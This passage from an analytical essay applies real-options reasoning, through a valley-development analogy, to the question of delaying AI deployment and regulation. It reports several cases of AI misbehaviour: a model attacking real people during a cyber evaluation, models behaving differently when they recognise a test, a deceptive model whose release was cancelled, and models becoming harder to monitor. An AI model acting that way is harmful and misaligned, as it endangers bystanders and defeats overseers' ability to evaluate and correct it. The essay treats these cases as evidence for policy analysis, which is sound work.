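Testing is also not always free or harmless, although the 1974 model assumes it is. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given its AI agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker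 has. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on that access and added real-time monitoring, and it resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A more realistic test can therefore teach more but also do more damage, just as a pilot project can damage a wild valley by bringing in roads and traffic.

### Tests that models recognise as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Suppose every harmless model passes a test, but a share f of harmful ones pass too. If the valley's planner relied on a test like this, waiting would be worth

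½(60) − ½(40f) = 30 − 20f

This exceeds the 25 from developing now only if f is below 0.25. A pass lowers the probability of harm from 50 to 20 per cent when f is 0.25, but only to 33 per cent when f is 0.5.

Nobody knows what f is for current models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for cases in which it did, using tools that read the model's internal activity. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect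 of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The same uncertainty makes good test results hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The results support releasing the newer models if training is the reason, but they are weak evidence of how those models would behave in real use if the models recognised the test.

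A failed safety test is more informative than a passed one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test from the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act on GPT-6.1 Astra's failure, but a pass would have been weaker evidence that the model was safe.

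With AI, waiting may also bring less information in future, whereas the valley's planner can count on the biologists' methods being as good next year as they are now. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which deprives monitors of a warning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

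The evaluation group METR reached a similarly qualified conclusion about Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion supports using the July models but gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

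### Who would act on the findings

The company that tests a model usually also decides whether to release it. Companies do sometimes follow the evidence, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra against its commercial interest. In the same month, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

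ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's call for a slowdown with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as the year before. A company can want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone, so a developer's stated concern is weak evidence of what it will do after bad news.

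Promises made in advance could be stronger evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos. But flexibility helps only while the company's aims stay the same. Competition may change them, and a binding promise protects against that.

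Outsiders can act only on what they are told. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave regulators and the public with little means of checking METR's conclusions. Buhai's model suggests that outsiders may have the least information when they need it most, because a firm in the model does best to stop publishing performance and safety results for a short time just before a major change. Buhai proposes testing this prediction on companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

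People who see the same evidence can disagree about whether it calls for action. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A regulator might be more willing than a company to act on bad news, but a new government can stop the regulator from receiving it. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety test results. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

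Public distrust can have the same effect as missing evidence. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, shows that if people give scientific evidence no weight, their view of a technology depends only on whether they expect a greater loss from wrongly blocking it or wrongly allowing it. Interest groups that start with different expectations then stay divided whatever researchers find. If officials share that distrust or follow voters who do, they are less likely to heed the evidence.

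AI may also have shaped the views of the people who make the later decision. The users who asked for GPT-4o back may have known better than OpenAI what was good for them, or they may have become attached to a model that was bad for them. Their request alone doesn't show which. The same problem arises when people who grew up without wilderness judge its loss. If voters come to rely on AI systems for advice about public affairs, including AI itself, their later approval of a release will be partly a result of that release. This is a reason to collect independent evidence before a technology spreads, and to give less weight to surveys of satisfied users afterwards.

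### Rivals and the cost of delay

Whether a rival's release defeats the purpose of waiting depends on the harm. GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness was a fault in one model, so a rival's release would cause the same harm only if its model had the same fault. But if the danger comes from an ability, such as finding security flaws in software, any model with that ability poses the same danger. The length of the wait also matters. If the rival is a year behind, the developer has time for a three-month test.

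People can lose little by waiting for a single model. Customers could use existing models until OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. People would lose much more in a general pause, because they would have no substitute. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning, arguing that regulatory barriers kept it from replacing dirtier energy and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from the resulting air pollution.

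Delaying AI deployment would only postpone some of its benefits, just as ore left in the ground can still be mined later, but other benefits would be lost for good, such as a treatment that comes too late for people who are ill now.

Rapid progress can strengthen the case for waiting when a business is deciding when to install AI. In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait to see how good the next AI models are. Suppose deployment costs 12 and today's AI earns 10 per period. The next models would earn either 10 or 30, with equal chances, but a system installed today captures only a tenth of any improvement. Without discounting, deploying now is worth 10 − 12 + 11 = 9, where 11 is the expected earnings in the second period. Waiting is also worth 9, because the firm has a one-half chance of gaining 30 − 12 = 18 and won't deploy if the better models don't arrive.

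If the next models would earn 5 more in either case, deploying now is worth 9.5 but waiting is worth 13. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but immediate deployment less attractive. A pilot can be better still if it teaches the firm how to use AI well. In the original example, a pilot that raised later earnings by a fifth would be worth 12 before its cost, so the firm should run it if it cost less than 3. The model includes only the firm's own profits, and progress in it doesn't depend on whether the firm buys anything. If the whole economy waited, progress might slow.

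### Putting the conditions together

Let q and m again be the probabilities that the information arrives in time and that the later decider heeds it, and let k be the probability that no rival acts first. If the three are independent, the probability that all the conditions hold is qmk. Suppose that someone develops the valley in the second period, whatever the outlook, if any condition fails. Waiting is then worth

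30qmk + 10(1 − qmk) = 10 + 20qmk

Waiting is worth more than the 25 from developing now only if qmk is above 0.75. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, their product is about 0.73 and waiting is worth about 24.6, so the planner should develop at once. If the three are equal, waiting is better only when each is above about 0.91.

The formula assumes that the planner receives the gains and bears the losses no matter who develops the valley, as might happen with a danger that affects everyone. If a rival kept everything instead, as in the earlier example of preemption, waiting would be worth only about 23.6 with the same probabilities.

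The three conditions may not be independent. Pressure from a rival can make a company less willing to heed bad news, and a change of government can end both the reporting of test results and the willingness to act on them. If the conditions always failed together, they would all hold 90 per cent of the time and waiting would be worth 28. If no two ever failed together, they would all hold 70 per cent of the time and waiting would be worth 24.

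These figures illustrate how the conditions combine. They are not estimates of the chances for any real AI system. The threshold of 0.75 comes from the valley's payoffs and falls when the possible loss is larger, as the table shows.

| Loss if things go badly | Value of developing now | Value of qmk above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 120 | −15 | 0.25 |
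| 400 | −155 | 0.075 |

The threshold is the first-period gain divided by the expected loss, which is half the second-period loss in the bad case. When the loss is above 60, the threshold may be even lower, because a planner who received no news would leave the valley alone.

### The case for slowing deployment

People who want to slow AI deployment can point to the bottom row of the table. If an AI system might do enormous, permanent damage, even a small chance of finding out whether it would and acting on the answer can justify a delay.

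Winter and Bullock reply that the possible benefits may be as large as the possible risks, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. As in the valley, however, only benefits lost during the wait count against waiting. A pandemic therefore counts against a year's delay only if AI deployed now would stop it and AI deployed a year later could not.

Their point about rivals is stronger. They argue that restricting AI in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. If that makes k zero, waiting has no benefit, however large the loss. Supporters of slower deployment therefore have to show both that the danger is serious and that waiting would change what eventually happens.

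### The case for postponing regulation

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies real options analysis to the regulator's decision. A government that has not yet passed an AI law can still choose one when it knows more, so an assessment of a new law should count the flexibility the government loses by passing it. Rinehart adds that AI would still be governed in the meantime, because US agencies can already use powers such as consumer protection and product recall.

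The argument depends on laws being hard to change, and there is some evidence that they are. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required another bill.

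But waiting to regulate preserves the government's choice only if nobody deploys irreversibly in the meantime. Suppose developers will develop the valley now unless the law stops them. Then having no law is worth 25, a permanent ban is worth zero, and a temporary ban that ends when the news arrives is worth 30. The reasoning against a permanent ban therefore also applies to having no law.

A temporary ban might become permanent, however. If the probability of this is s, the ban is worth 30(1 − s), which is better than no law only if s is below about 17 per cent. The size of the possible benefit now matters, because a permanent ban loses all of it. If the valley's good outcome were 600 instead of 60, having no law would be worth 295 and the ban 300(1 − s), so s would have to be below 2 per cent. If the good outcome were still 60 but the possible loss were 400, having no law would be worth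 −155, and even a ban that was certain to become permanent would be better. As with climate policy, either choice can lead to a lasting commitment, and the prospect of learning more is not enough to determine which one to avoid.

Kaivanto reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the expected losses from wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing it. If the loss from wrongly blocking it is much smaller, the regulator should block it now, and if that loss is much larger, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, provided the evidence would let it tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. A regulatory sandbox can bring a technology into this middle range by limiting its use. Limiting use seems easier for a medical chatbot in ten hospitals than for a general-purpose model whose weights anyone could copy.

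### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose keeping both choices open through "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but start building the capacity to regulate it well. They assume there is a real chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, that its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be necessary. They also assume that building the institutions for this takes years, because governments must recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information. A government that waits for unmistakable evidence will therefore be unable to respond in time.

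Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would make information more likely to arrive and officials more likely to be able to use it. Companies would report safety information confidentially to the government and publish whatever is not sensitive, and independent auditors would check that companies follow their own safety plans. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models count as "frontier" models, so that they could update the definition quickly. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to place little burden on companies. The abandoned Commerce Department rule, for example, would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

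Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this capacity, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. The valley example supports a more limited conclusion. Suppose q, m and k are each 0.9 and better institutions would raise q to 0.95. Waiting would then be worth about 25.4, making it the better choice, but the planner would gain only about 0.4 over developing now. If the possible loss were 400, the same improvement would be worth about 8. Large stakes justify much more spending, but the amount still depends on how much the spending changes the probabilities.

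The proposal also leaves open what happens while governments prepare. Better-informed officials cannot recall published weights, just as a better-staffed agency cannot restore a developed valley. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may stop being enough if serious dangers appear. They suggest, among other tools, a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. If the trigger were a dangerous ability that tests can detect before release, such a rule could delay the least reversible releases without affecting others. Its designers would have to choose a test that a model cannot pass merely by recognising that it is being tested.
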